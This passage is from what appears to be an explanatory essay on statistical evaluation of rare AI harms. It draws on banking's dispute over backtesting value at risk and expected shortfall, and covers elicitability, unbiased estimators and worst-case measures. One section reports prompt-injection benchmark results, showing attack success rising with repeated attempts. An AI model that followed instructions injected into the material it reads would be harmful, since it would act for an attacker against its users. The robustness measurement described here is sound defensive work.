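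The polynomial condition implies that no unbiased estimator exists when k is larger than n. For example, a thousand tests can't give an unbiased estimate of the chance of at least one failure in a million uses. That chance is still elicitable because it is a one-to-one transformation of p. A reported chance of 50% corresponds to a failure rate of about 0.7 per million, which an auditor can score with squared error on individual cases.

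The scoring wouldn't help much with a thousand cases. Even a 99% chance of at least one failure in a million uses implies a rate of only 4.6 failures per million uses. If that forecast were right, a thousand cases would contain no failures more than 99.5% of the time. When that happens, a forecast of 1% would score better.

### When some requests are harder than others

Ordinary use draws a fresh prompt each time, so p can stand for the failure rate over all traffic. This doesn't work for repeated attacks on the same request, because some requests are much easier to break than others. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives results for an older Anthropic model on a benchmark of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads. The last column shows what would happen if every case had the same chance of success.

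| Attempts | Reported success rate | With a uniform rate of 4.7% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| 100 | 63% | 99% |

An evaluator should therefore apply the estimator to each request separately and average the results. This requires at least k attempts per request, no matter how many requests are tested. Suppose half of all requests succeed on every attempt and the other half never succeed. With one attempt each, the results look the same as if every request had a 50% chance of success. After ten attempts each, the share of requests that succeeded at least once would be 50% in the first case and 99.9% in the second.

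Singh and Singh (2026) proved a general version in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*. If an evaluator pools the success counts from n attempts per task, the evaluator can learn only the averages of p, p² and so on up to the nth power, even with unlimited tasks. They measured the resulting uncertainty using public data with 10,000 attempts at each of several hundred mathematics and programming problems. With counts from 16 attempts per problem, the share of problems still unsolved after 1,000 attempts was uncertain by a factor of 1.5 in the best of four cases and more than 2,600 in the worst.

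Some researchers fill the gap with a model of how difficulty varies. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026), for example, assumes that the success probabilities follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. Forecasts from such models can be useful, but they depend on the assumed curve. On one of Singh and Singh's four datasets, a beta forecast understated the unsolved share by a factor of at least 85, compared with a smoothed version of the full data.

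The estimator doesn't apply when attackers learn from their earlier attempts, because the attempts are no longer independent. An evaluator can instead run complete attacks of k attempts each and calculate the share that succeed. This share is an unbiased estimate, but each complete attack counts as only one trial.

### Scoring several outcomes at once

An unbiased estimator also provides a way to score forecasts. Variance has no strictly consistent penalty based on one outcome, but if y₁ and y₂ are independent draws from the same distribution, ½(y₁ − y₂)² equals the variance on average. *Multi-Observation Elicitation* therefore scores a forecast x of the variance with

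(x − ½(y₁ − y₂)²)².

This penalty is squared error around an unbiased estimate, so the true variance has the lowest expected penalty. The forecaster in the previous section who had the exact variance but a poor mean therefore achieves the minimum, and her rival's expected penalty is 2.0 higher.

A metric is n-observation elicitable if it has a strictly consistent penalty that uses n independent outcomes at once. Any metric with an unbiased estimator from n cases qualifies. Han, Wang and Wu (2025), in *Higher-order Gini indices*, apply the idea to measures of inequality such as the Gini deviation, which is half the average absolute difference between two draws. They score an estimate x of this deviation with the penalty (2x − |y₁ − y₂|)². They also note that the requirement gets weaker as n grows, since a penalty can always ignore the extra outcomes.

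Scoring with two outcomes at a time can require far fewer reported numbers than scoring with one. Scoring how concentrated a model's answers are across 50 categories then takes one number instead of 49, because the sum of the squared category probabilities is the chance that two answers fall in the same category. The auditor scores a forecast of that chance and takes the square root if necessary.

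The outcomes have to come from the right distribution. Two answers to the same prompt measure how much the model varies on that prompt, while answers to two randomly drawn prompts measure variation across all traffic. Evaluators of chat models can obtain either kind of pair, whereas a weather forecaster gets only one outcome for each day.

### When bias matters

Bias is often a minor problem. Plugging the observed rate into √p or 1 − (1 − p)^k gives an estimate that converges to the true value as the number of trials grows. In the earlier example with k = 5 and a true rate of 10%, using 200 trials instead of 10 reduces the bias from 6 percentage points to about 0.3, while the standard error is still about 7 points. Bias matters more when an evaluator averages over thousands of requests with only a few attempts at each. Adding requests reduces the random error in the average but not the bias,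 which would stay at 6 points in the 10-trial example.

Confidence intervals don't require an unbiased estimator. If [a, b] is a 95% interval for the failure rate, then 1 − (1 − a)^k and 1 − (1 − b)^k form a 95% interval for the chance of a failure in k uses, even when k exceeds the sample size. Singh and Singh give a version for requests of differing difficulty. If a and b bound the share of requests that resist n attempts, the share that resists k attempts lies between a^(k/n) and b. For example, if 80 of 100 requests resist 16 attempts, the 95% interval for the attacker's success rate over 1,000 attempts runs from 13% to almost 100%.

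After n trials without a failure, the upper 95% confidence bound on the failure rate p solves (1 − p)^n = 0.05. This bound is roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A thousand trials without a failure put the failure rate below about 0.3%, which still allows 3,000 failures in a million uses. A developer would need about 58 million trials without a failure to show, with the same confidence, that the chance of any failure in a million uses is at most 5%.

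Developers use these tools unevenly when reporting on deployed models. According to a 2026 VentureBeat comparison, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.8 gave prompt-injection success rates at 1, 10 and 100 attempts on one benchmark and at 1 and 200 on others. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 gave a single score, and Google published no injection results for Gemini 3. The success rate can rise greatly with the number of attempts. For the earlier Opus 4.6 operating a graphical interface without safeguards, VentureBeat reported a rate of 17.8% at one attempt and 78.6% at 200.

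An observed rate of zero also needs an upper bound. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack on Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. If those scenarios were a random sample of the ones that matter, the true success rate could still be as high as 2.3%.

Attackers rarely resemble a random sample, though. Willison (2026) discussed a case in which 6,000 injection attempts had failed. The 3/n rule would put the success rate below 0.05%, but only for attacks drawn from the same source as those 6,000. Willison warned that someone with a more sophisticated approach might still get through, and advised against deploying systems where an injection could cause irreversible damage.

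## The dispute in banking over expected shortfall

Bank supervisors have checked loss forecasts against outcomes since the 1990s, so they encountered the problem with expected shortfall (ES) well before anyone proposed the measure for AI systems. The resulting dispute lasted years, partly because people used "backtest" for two different procedures.

### From value at risk to expected shortfall

A bank that trades securities has to hold capital against possible losses. In 1996 the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for banks, began letting banks calculate this capital with their own models. The models produced a value at risk (VaR), a quantile of the loss distribution. A bank's one-day 99% VaR is the loss it expects to exceed on 1% of days.

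VaR does not depend on the size of the losses beyond it. In the running example, the 95% VaR of the harm score is 5, and it would still be 5 if the two answers that scored 9 had scored 10. The same change would raise ES over the worst 5% from 7.2 to 7.6.

VaR can also make diversification look dangerous. Suppose two independent loans each have a 4% chance of losing 100. The 95% VaR of each loan is zero, but the chance that at least one of them defaults is 7.84%, so the 95% VaR of the pair is 100. ES over the worst 5% is 80 for each loan and about 103 for the pair, well below the sum of 160. Economists call a risk measure coherent if it meets four axioms, including that the risk of a combined portfolio never exceeds the sum of the separate risks. ES is coherent, but VaR isn't because it can violate this axiom.

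In October 2013 the Basel Committee proposed replacing the 99% VaR with ES over the worst 2.5% of outcomes. It chose 2.5% because the two measures are nearly equal when losses are normally distributed. They differ more when the tail is heavier. *Backtesting Expected Shortfall* (Acerbi and Szekely, 2014) gives a VaR of 4.54 and an ES of 5.04 for a Student t distribution with three degrees of freedom.

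### The traffic-light test

Supervisors check VaR by counting exceptions, the days on which the bank lost more than its VaR. Over 250 trading days, a correct 99% VaR produces 2.5 exceptions on average. Four or fewer put the model in the green zone, five to nine in the yellow zone and ten or more in the red zone. Under the 1996 rules, the capital requirement was 3 times the model's VaR in the green zone, rising through the yellow zone to 4 times in the red.

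A correct model lands in the green zone 89% of the time and in the red zone about once in 4,000 years. But the test is weak, because if losses exceed a model's VaR on 2% of days, twice the stated rate, the model still lands in the green zone 44% of the time.

The test is popular because the supervisor needs only the forecasts and the outcomes. If the VaR forecasts are right, each day has a 1% chance of being an exception, independently of the other days, no matter how the bank made its forecasts.

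### Why expected shortfall cannot be scored alone

Gneiting's result that ES is not elicitable rests on the fact that ES lacks convex level sets, which Stefan Weber had shown in 2006. This means that two systems can have the same ES while a mixture of them has a different one. For example, one system might always cause harm of 1, while another causes harm of 2 in 2.5% of cases and none otherwise. Both have an ES of 1 over the worst 5% of cases. In an equal mixture of the two, 1.25% of cases cause harm of 2 and 50% cause harm of 1, so the worst 5% average 1.25.

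A formula that Rockafellar and Uryasev published in 2000 explains where the extra 0.25 comes from, and most of the later results in the dispute depend on it. Let s be the share of cases in the tail, here 0.05. For any threshold v, define

A(v) = v + E[max(Y − v, 0)]/s.

Raising v by a small amount adds that amount to the first term and subtracts P(Y > v)/s times that amount from the second. The two changes cancel when P(Y > v) = s, which is when v is the VaR, and A then equals the ES. In the running example, A(4) is 8.2, A(5) is 7.2 and A(8) is 8.4. The lowest value, 7.2, is the ES.

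For a mixture of two systems, A(v) is the average of their separate values. The first system's value is lowest only at v = 1 and the second's only at v = 0. No single threshold minimizes both, so the mixture's lowest value is above 1. If the two systems had the same VaR, one threshold would minimize both and the ES of the mixture would also be 1. This is why ES becomes elicitable once the VaR is known, a property that *What is the best risk measure in practice?* (Emmer, Kratz and Tasche, 2013) calls conditional elicitability.

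Many people in finance took the negative result to mean that ES could not be backtested at all. In March 2013 the trade magazine *Risk* ran the headline "Mooted VaR substitute cannot be back-tested, says top quant". Kou and Peng (2014), in *On the Measurement of Economic Tail Risk*, made the narrower claim that ES could not be backtested using a scoring function because no such function existed for it. The Basel Committee's 2013 proposal used ES to set capital but kept VaR for the backtest. The International Association of Insurance Supervisors instead adopted VaR for its capital standard, citing the lack of a backtest for ES as one reason.

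### Three tests that worked

Acerbi and Szekely, who worked at the financial analytics company MSCI, answered by building three backtests for ES. Suppose a bank forecasts an ES of eₜ for day t and loses yₜ. The first two tests use only the exceptions, which are now the days when the loss was above the VaR for the same tail:

Z₁ = 1 − (1/N) Σ yₜ/eₜ and Z₂ = 1 − (1/(Ts)) Σ yₜ/eₜ.

Both sums run over the N exceptions in T days. Z₁ tests whether the losses on those days were as large as forecast. Z₂ divides by the expected number of exceptions, Ts, so it also responds when there are too many exceptions. Each averages zero if the forecasts are right, and a negative value suggests that the bank underestimated its risk.

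For example, a bank should expect 6.25 exceptions in 250 days when s is 2.5%. Suppose it has nine, and the losses on those days average 1.2 times the forecast ES. Then Z₁ is −0.2 and Z₂ is about −0.73. Acerbi and Szekely found that, for all but very heavy-tailed distributions, a Z₂ threshold of −0.7 gives a false-alarm rate of about 5%, and a threshold of −1.8 gives a rate of about 0.01%. The bank's Z₂ is just below −0.7, so it fails at the 5% level.

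The third test, Z₃, uses the bank's whole forecast distribution. It ranks each day's outcome within that day's forecast, applies the full set of ranks to every day's distribution, and compares the resulting ES with the average ES from uniformly distributed ranks.

Acerbi and Szekely simulated 250-day samples to see how often each test detects a wrong forecast. The false-alarm rate was about 4% in the cases below. They did not apply Z₁ where the VaR was also wrong, because Z₁ is meant for use after another test has checked the VaR.

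| Error in the forecast | Z₁ | Z₂ | Z₃ | Basel VaR test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True losses are 22% larger | – | 52% | 25% | 37% |
| True tail is heavier, VaR for the same tail is right | 73% | 29% | 63% | 25% |
| True tail is heavier, variance is right | – | 12% | 49% | 12% |

The ES tests can thus be more powerful than the VaR test, although none is best in every case. Acerbi and Szekely suggested using either Z₂ alone or Z₁ together with the VaR test. Z₂ alone would miss most errors in the shape of the tail, but a supervisor who uses it with the fixed thresholds needs only two numbers per day, the forecast ES and the size of any exception. The other two tests require the bank to store part or all of its forecast distribution.

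Acerbi and Szekely also argued that elicitability had nothing to do with backtesting. They pointed out that supervisors had never used VaR's scoring function, and that risk managers had long tested forecasts of variance, which isn't elicitable either. In their view, elicitability helps a bank choose among several models of the same portfolio, but a supervisor has to judge each bank's model by itself.

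Acerbi and Szekely were right that ES can be tested, but its testability is not fully separate from elicitability. ES has no identification function of its own, so each of their tests also needs a VaR forecast or a full distribution. Three years later, their *General properties of backtestable statistics* (2017) listed elicitability as a necessary condition for a statistic to be backtestable in a strict sense.

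### A score for the pair

The 2014 paper also proposed a function for scoring VaR and ES together. It worked only if ES was below a fixed multiple of VaR, and the proof showed only that the true pair scored better than nearby forecasts. Fissler and Ziegel then found the general family of such functions and proved that they work. Their result settled the regulatory question and refuted Frongillo and Kash's conjecture that a metric like ES could not become elicitable jointly with another metric.

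With losses counted as positive, the score for a VaR forecast v, an ES forecast e and an outcome y is

S(v, e, y) = sG(v) + 1{y > v}(G(y) − G(v)) + s[h(e)(a − e) + H(e)],

where a = v + max(y − v, 0)/s. The function G never decreases, H is increasing and strictly concave, meaning that its graph lies below its tangent lines, and h is the slope of H. The terms in G are a consistent score for VaR alone, and the rest depends on both forecasts.

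The simplest useful case, for positive e, has G = 0 and H(e) = log e. After division by s the score is a/e + log e − 1, and because the average of a is A(v), its expected value is

A(v)/e + log e − 1.

Whatever e is, the best v is the one that makes A(v) smallest, which is the VaR. A(v) then equals the ES, and ES/e + log e is lowest when e equals the ES. Both forecasts are therefore best when they are true. (The VaR forecast is the only best one if the quantile is unique. In the running example, exactly 5% of scores are above 5, so every v from 5 to 6 does equally well.)

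The true pair in that example, a VaR of 5 and an ES of 7.2, has an expected score of 1.97. A forecaster who gets the VaR right but puts the ES at 5 scores 2.05, while one who gets the ES right but puts the VaR at 4 does worse, at 2.11. A forecaster with the right ES can therefore score worse than one with the wrong ES, and the joint score for the mean and variance has the same drawback.

Fissler and Ziegel's theorem also covers weighted averages of ES at several tail shares. Scoring such an average requires a quantile forecast for each share and a forecast of the average itself.

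### Absolute and comparative backtests

The joint score made a comparative backtest of ES possible. In *Expected Shortfall is jointly elicitable with Value at Risk*, Fissler, Ziegel and Gneiting (2015) proposed comparing the bank's model with a standard procedure, perhaps one that the regulator specifies. The supervisor computes the average difference between the two methods' scores and divides it by its standard error. The bank's model goes in the green zone if it is significantly better than the standard procedure, the red zone if it is significantly worse, and the yellow zone otherwise. Fissler and colleagues compare requiring a bank to reach the green zone with requiring a drug company to show that its product is better than the existing treatment.

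An absolute backtest can pass a model that ignores useful information. Fissler and colleagues simulated returns whose mean changes every day. One model used each day's mean, while the other used only the long-run distribution of returns. When the bank used the informed model and the standard procedure was the uninformed one, the comparative test put the bank in the green zone 87% of the time, and the traffic-light test did so 89% of the time. When they swapped the models, the traffic-light test put the bank in the green zone just as often, because the uninformed model's exceptions also occur independently on 1% of days. The comparative test treats the two models symmetrically, so it would put the uninformed one in the red zone about 87% of the time.

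*Verification of Internal Risk Measure Estimates* (Davis, 2014) discusses a more absurd case, which Holzmann and Eulert devised. A forecaster of the 95% VaR gives an enormous number on 95 days out of every 100 and a very low one on the other five. Losses exceed the forecast on almost exactly 5% of days, so the forecaster passes a test that counts such losses while ignoring the market. Davis used a consistent score for VaR to compare this forecaster with a simple data-driven algorithm on weekly returns of the FTSE 100 share index. The algorithm had the better average score in every 500-week window he plotted.

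Nolde and Ziegel found less extreme examples in a simulation with 5,000 test days. Some models that assumed the wrong distribution still had almost exactly the right share of exceptions, so that share is a poor guide to which model forecasts best.

Acerbi and Szekely still had reasons to prefer absolute tests. Banks hold different portfolios, so their average scores aren't comparable. An average score also doesn't show the direction of an error, and can favour a model that slightly underestimates risk over one that overestimates it by more, though a supervisor would usually prefer the latter. Fissler and colleagues raised a separate problem with absolute tests, that a bank that fails one may have to fall back on an even worse standard procedure. These arguments are compatible, since a supervisor can use both kinds of test.

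### A bias of known sign

An absolute test of ES has to use a VaR forecast, which may itself be wrong. In their 2017 paper, Acerbi and Szekely looked for a test that such errors would affect little. They defined a statistic as backtestable if it has an identification function Z(x, y), whose expected value is zero exactly when the forecast x is right, with the extra condition that this expected value always increases with x. A negative average then means the forecast is too low, and a lower forecast gives a more negative average. The mean meets the definition, and so do quantiles when the loss distribution is continuous and strictly increasing, but ES does not.

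For ES they proposed a test that comes close:

Z(e, v, y) = e − v − max(y − v, 0)/s.

Its expected value is e − A(v). Since A(v) is never below the true ES, this is at most e − ES, with equality when v is the true VaR. An error in the VaR forecast in either direction can therefore only bias the test toward finding the ES forecast too low. On average, a bank that underestimates its ES can't hide this by changing its VaR forecast. Acerbi and Szekely call the test a ridge backtest because a walker who strays from a ridge on either side ends up lower.

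The bias is also small when the VaR forecast is nearly right, because A(v) is almost flat near its lowest point. The table shows this for normally distributed losses with a standard deviation of 1 and a tail share of 2.5%. The true VaR is 1.96, and the bank correctly forecasts its ES of 2.34. The entries are average test results as a percentage of ES, and should be zero.

| VaR forecast | Z₂ from 2014 | Ridge backtest |
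|---|---|---|
| 1.80 | −35% | −1.4% |
| 1.96 | 0% | 0% |
| 2.10 | +25% | −0.9% |

The +25% entry is dangerous because, with a VaR forecast of 2.10, a bank could understate its ES by a fifth and still get an average Z₂ about 6% above zero. For this reason, Acerbi and Szekely recommend the ridge backtest over their own earlier test. The ridge backtest's bias makes overestimates of ES harder to catch, but supervisors rarely try to catch those.

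The ridge backtest also estimates the size of an error, which the VaR test cannot do. If a bank has exceptions on 3% of days instead of 1%, its VaR forecast is too low, but the true value could be slightly higher or many times higher, depending on the shape of the tail. By contrast, an average ridge result of −2 million means the ES forecast is about 2 million too low, as long as the VaR forecast is roughly right.

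### What can be verified without assuming much

All of these averages have to converge as data accumulate, and Davis's main objection to ES is that this requires stronger assumptions for ES than for VaR. He shows that when VaR forecasts are correct, the share of exceptions converges to the stated rate under almost any process that could generate the losses, as long as the conditional distributions are continuous. For the mean, and so for measures such as ES that average over a tail, his theorem needs finite variances and further conditions on how the squared outcomes accumulate, none of which can be checked from the data.

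Heavy tails make this a practical problem. In the FTSE 100 data, Davis estimated that the chance of a weekly loss greater than x falls roughly as x to the power −2.35. With that exponent, losses beyond a high threshold average 1.74 times the threshold, but with an exponent of −1.5 they would average three times as much as the threshold. The difference comes largely from losses bigger than any in the sample, about which the data contain little information.

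Davis also doubts that anyone can check the extreme quantiles used to set capital, such as 99.5% or beyond. He compares estimating them to designing flood barriers, where engineers combine models with sparse data and hope the forecast is never tested. Daily monitoring inside a bank, at a level such as 95%, is more like weather forecasting because exceptions are frequent enough to count.

### Other measures and other estimates

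One response, favoured by Kou and Peng, was to use median shortfall, which is the median of the losses beyond VaR instead of their mean. The median shortfall beyond the 95% VaR is the 97.5% VaR, so supervisors could test it by counting exceptions and score it like any other quantile. But like VaR, it does not reflect the size of the losses beyond it. In the running example, the worst five scores are 6, 6, 6, 9 and 9, and their median would stay at 6 however much worse the last two became.

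Expectiles are another candidate. The expectile at level τ is the number x that satisfies

τE[max(Y − x, 0)] = (1 − τ)E[max(x − Y, 0)].

The expectile at τ = 0.5 is the mean, and a higher τ gives more weight to outcomes above x. The 95% expectile of the harm score in the running example is about 4.1. Ziegel, Bellini and others showed that, among risk measures that depend only on the loss distribution, only expectiles with τ of at least 0.5 are both coherent and elicitable. A regulator would set τ to 0.99855 to match the 99% VaR for normal losses.

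That number has no simple meaning as a proportion of bad days, which makes expectiles hard to explain. Acerbi and Szekely object, more technically, that an expectile can assign a stock and an option to buy that stock less risk as a pair than the sum of their separate risks. The two gain and lose value together, so owning both should provide no protection. They also show that the natural backtest for an expectile gives only a range for its true value, which widens at the extreme levels regulators would use.

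Marcin Pitera and Thorsten Schmidt (2018), in *Unbiased Estimation of Risk*, questioned how banks estimate these measures. Suppose a bank assumes normal losses, estimates their mean and standard deviation from 50 days, and puts the estimates into the formula for the 99% VaR. Even if the assumption is correct, losses will exceed the result on about 1.3% of days instead of the intended 1%, because underestimating VaR adds more exceptions than overestimating it by the same amount removes. Pitera and Schmidt therefore call an estimator unbiased if a position has zero risk once the bank has added the estimated capital, with the estimation error counted as part of the risk. For VaR under normal losses, this means using a slightly larger multiple of the standard deviation. This property differs from being right on average and is closer to what a backtest measures.

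### Testing every day

The traffic-light test looks at a fixed window of 250 days. Wang, Wang and Ziegel (2022), in *E-backtesting*, designed a test that a supervisor can check every day and stop at any time. It treats each day as a bet against the bank's forecasts. A bet of 1 pays

max(y − v, 0)/(s(e − v)),

which is zero unless the loss exceeds the VaR forecast. Statisticians call such a payoff an e-value if it averages at most 1 when the forecasts are right.

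The average payoff is (A(v) − v)/(e − v). If the VaR forecast is right and the ES forecast is not too low, this is at most 1, so the supervisor cannot profit on average. If the ES forecast is too low, A(v) is greater than e and the bet is favourable, whatever VaR the bank reports. The supervisor starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and bets part of it every day. If the forecasts are sound, the chance that the stake ever reaches 20 is at most one in 20, so the supervisor can reject them at the 5% level when it does, without needing a model of the losses.

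In the running example, suppose a developer correctly reports the VaR as 5 but reports the ES as 6 instead of 7.2. The bet then pays 20 when an answer scores 6, 80 when it scores 9 and nothing otherwise, for an average of 2.2. An auditor who bets 2% of the stake on each case would multiply the stake by 20 after about 320 cases at the typical rate of growth. As in the ridge backtest, a wrong VaR forecast can make the bet favourable even if the ES is right, so a rejection doesn't prove that the ES was too low.

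A simpler approach is to test VaR at several levels at once, which *Multinomial VaR Backtests* (2016) presents as an implicit test of ES. Emmer, Kratz and Tasche had suggested approximating ES by an average of a few VaRs. If losses follow a standard normal distribution, the average of the VaRs at 97.5%, 98.125%, 98.75% and 99.375% is 2.20, about 6% below the true ES for the worst 2.5% of outcomes. A model that passes at all four levels probably has roughly the right tail, though the test doesn't measure how far losses go beyond the 99.375% VaR.

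### The rule now in force

The Basel Committee's current standard, like its 2013 proposal, uses ES to set capital but still uses VaR for backtesting. ES over the worst 2.5% of outcomes, calibrated to a period of market stress, determines the capital for trading desks that use internal models. For the backtest, supervisors compare the bank's one-day 99% VaR with 250 days of results. They use the same three zones, with a capital multiplier that now runs from 1.5 in the green zone to 2 in the red.

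To keep using its own model, each trading desk must also have no more than 12 exceptions in a year at the 99% level and no more than 30 at the 97.5% level. A correct model would average 2.5 exceptions at 99% and 6.25 at 97.5%. The standard does not require supervisors to compare a bank's ES forecasts with its losses.

Countries have adopted the standard at different speeds. Canada, Japan and Switzerland were applying it by early 2025. In June 2025 the European Commission postponed it to January 2027. Britain chose the same date for most of its rules, but in July 2025 its regulator proposed delaying the part on internal models until January 2028. US regulators proposed their version in July 2023 and had not finalized it by the start of 2026. During these delays the older rules still apply, and under them banks both calculate capital from VaR and backtest it.

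## Measures of worst-case harm

Evaluators of AI systems can borrow value at risk (VaR) and expected shortfall (ES) from banking. They can also choose measures that depend on how much a model will be used, such as the worst outcome expected in n uses. The table covers seven measures, assuming that cases are independent and that the shape of the harm distribution is not known in advance.

| Measure | Can a score rank forecasts? | Does an unbiased estimator exist? | Can a backtest reject a forecast? |
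|---|---|---|---|
| Probability that harm exceeds a threshold | Yes | Yes, from one case | Yes |
| Extreme quantile (VaR) | Yes | No | Yes |
| ES | Only with the VaR | No | Only with the VaR |
| Logarithm of the expected exponential of harm | Yes | No | Yes |
| Expected worst outcome among n uses | With n outcomes at a time | Yes, from n cases | With n outcomes at a time |
| Median worst outcome among n uses | Yes | No | Yes |
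| Worst possible outcome | No | No | Only if the forecast is too low |

The first measure is a failure rate in which "failure" means harm above the threshold, so it can be estimated and checked from data to the same extent as other failure rates.

### Quantiles, expected shortfall and exponentials

A quantile has no unbiased estimator. If harm is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, the 99% quantile is 0 when p is below 1% and 1 when p is above 1%. The average of any estimator based on a fixed number of cases is a polynomial in p, so it changes continuously and can't match this jump.

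The usual backtest of a quantile can reject a correct forecast when the scale is coarse. Fissler, Liu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Elicitability and identifiability of tail risk measures* that a quantile is elicitable for every distribution, but the usual identification function works only if exactly the stated share of outcomes lies at or below the quantile. In the running example, the 99% quantile of the harm score is 9 and no answer scores higher, so an auditor who expects 1% of answers to exceed 9 could reject a forecast of 9 even though it is correct. The auditor should instead check that at most 1% of answers score above 9 and at least 1% score 9 or more.

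ES has no unbiased estimator either. When harm is 0 or 1 and p is the probability of harm, any estimator's expected value is a polynomial in p for a fixed sample size. ES over the worst 5% is not a polynomial, because it equals 20p until p reaches 5% and stays at 1 after that. The average of the worst 5% of the sample tends to underestimate ES. By Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula, this average equals the minimum, over all thresholds v, of v plus the sample average of max(y − v, 0)/0.05. When v is the true VaR, the expression equals the true ES on average, but the minimum in each sample can't be higher than the value at the true VaR. With 20 prompts from the running example, the worst 5% is a single prompt, and its score averages 6.0 when the true ES is 7.2.

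Fissler, Liu and colleagues prove a general rule that covers the pairing of ES with VaR. If an elicitable measure has a strictly consistent score that increases with the outcome, then applying the measure only to outcomes in the tail gives a result that is jointly elicitable with the quantile at which the tail begins. ES is the result when the measure is the mean.

The fourth measure is (1/γ) log E[exp(γY)], where a larger γ gives more weight to severe harm. It is elicitable because it is a one-to-one transformation of the mean of exp(γY). If a forecast x is right, the average of 1 − exp(γ(y − x)) over the observed harms y should be close to zero, which provides a backtest. The measure has no unbiased estimator because of the logarithm.

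This measure can depend heavily on a few cases. In the running example with γ = 1, it is 5.2, and the 2% of answers that score 9 contribute 89% of the mean inside the logarithm. A sample of 50 answers contains no 9s about 36% of the time, and then the estimate is around 3.

### The worst of n uses

An evaluator can get an unbiased estimate of the expected worst outcome among n uses by running n cases and taking the highest harm score. With more than n cases, the evaluator can average the highest score over every subset of n cases.

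When n is at least 2, no penalty based on one outcome at a time can properly evaluate estimates of the expected worst score in n uses. Suppose every answer to prompts from one source scores 3, while answers to prompts from another score 0 or 4 with equal probability. For two uses, the expected worst score is 3 for each source. In an equal blend of the two, a quarter of answers score 0, half score 3 and a quarter score 4, so the expected worst score rises to 3.25. The measure's level sets are therefore not convex, as they would have to be if it were elicitable. This agrees with a theorem in *On the Measurement of Economic Tail Risk*, which implies that a weighted average of quantiles with fixed weights is elicitable only if it is the mean or, in effect, a single quantile. The expected worst of n is such an average, with weight nu^(n − 1) on the quantile at level u.

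*Multi-Observation Elicitation* gives an approach for scoring a forecast x of the expected worst harm in n uses. An auditor collects n outcomes, y₁ to yₙ, and penalizes the forecast by (x − max(y₁, …, yₙ))². Each group of n uses then counts as one observation. If harm scores are whole numbers from 0 to 10, the developer could instead publish ten probabilities, p₁ to p₁₀, where pₖ is the chance of a score of at least k. The expected worst score in n uses is the sum of 1 − (1 − pₖ)ⁿ over the ten values of k, and an auditor can score each pₖ on single outcomes.

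The median worst outcome is easier to estimate. If F(x) is the chance that one use causes harm of at most x, then the worst of n independent uses is at most x with probability F(x)ⁿ. Setting F(x)ⁿ = 1/2 gives F(x) = 0.5^(1/n), so the median worst outcome is the quantile of single-use harm at that level. For 100 uses it is the 99.3% quantile, and for a million uses it is the harm that about 0.7 uses per million exceed.

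Like VaR, the median worst outcome does not reflect how bad the most extreme outcomes are. If one use in ten million causes a catastrophe, a million uses have only about a 10% chance of including one, so the median would be the same whether that catastrophe harmed ten people or ten million.

### Why nobody can score the worst possible outcome

The worst possible outcome is the highest level of harm that the distribution allows. If a model's harm score never exceeds 5 on one source of prompts but can reach 10 on another, the worst possible score on any mixture of the two is 10, however rare the second source is. *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties* (Brehmer and Strokorb, 2019) calls a functional a max-functional if its value for a mixture is always the larger of its values for the two components. Another example is the exponent that describes how fast a heavy tail declines,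 such as the −2.35 that Davis estimated for weekly share losses, because the heavier of two tails determines how fast the mixture's tail declines.

No max-functional is elicitable unless it is constant. This theorem assumes that any mixture of two distributions under consideration is also under consideration, and that expected penalties are finite. The penalty need not be smooth or continuous. The usual test can't rule out elicitability here, because max-functionals have convex level sets.

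The proof compares two forecasts, 5 and 10, as the blend changes. Let D be the expected penalty for forecasting 5 minus the expected penalty for forecasting 10. When all prompts come from the first source, 5 is correct, so a strictly consistent penalty would make D negative. When all come from the second, 10 is correct and D is positive. D changes linearly with the share of prompts from the second source, so it is zero at some share in between. At that share the two forecasts have the same expected penalty even though 10 is right and 5 is wrong, which contradicts strict consistency.

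Using several outcomes at once doesn't help either. D is then a polynomial in the share instead of a straight line, but it still has to cross zero.

Brehmer and Strokorb also considered asking the forecaster for more numbers, which works for ES. They proved that under certain conditions no finite number of reports is enough, so the elicitation complexity, as defined by Frongillo and Kash, is infinite. The proof requires that each reported number be elicitable and change continuously as sources mix, and that the possible reports fill out a region rather than, say, a curve. It also requires that the functional have no largest attainable value, as when harm is measured in money lost and has no upper limit.

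The last condition fails for a score capped at 10. The ten probabilities p₁ to p₁₀ then determine the worst possible score, which is the highest k for which pₖ is above zero. This is little use in practice, because no finite sample can distinguish a probability of zero from a small enough positive probability.

Even a forecast of the entire distribution doesn't solve the problem. Suppose a model's true worst score is 5, and a forecast matches the true distribution except that it moves one millionth of the probability to a score of 10. Under the logarithmic score, this error raises the expected penalty by only about 0.000001. Brehmer and Strokorb prove that every proper scoring rule, meaning a penalty whose expected value is lowest when the forecast is the true distribution, allows errors like this with an arbitrarily small increase in the expected penalty.

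An auditor can still refute a forecast that is too low, since one answer scoring 7 disproves a claimed maximum of 5. But if the true maximum is 5, no answer can disprove a claimed maximum of 10.

The theorem does not cover high quantiles or ES. Statisticians often estimate a tail exponent just so they can extrapolate to one of these, and an auditor can score that forecast even though the exponent can't be scored. Brehmer and Strokorb leave open how far the conditions for infinite complexity can be relaxed. They also warn that, even for an elicitable functional, scores can vary so much between samples that a sample of practical size may be too small to compare forecasts.

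### When the data are too few

Suppose a developer forecasts the level of harm that one use in a million exceeds. This is a quantile, so it is elicitable and can be backtested. But a test of 10,000 prompts will contain no exceedances 99% of the time if the forecast is right, and 90% of the time if the true rate is ten times higher. At the forecast rate, an evaluator who wants ten exceedances on average needs ten million prompts.

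Comparing quantile forecasts on only 10,000 prompts can favor the less accurate one. The standard penalty for a quantile forecast increases with the forecast's distance above each outcome it exceeds, so when no outcome exceeds either of two forecasts, the lower one always scores better. A developer who understates the quantile therefore beats an auditor who has it right, unless the test includes an outcome above the developer's figure. The auditor's forecast has a lower expected penalty only because of rare outcomes, which a test of this size will probably miss.

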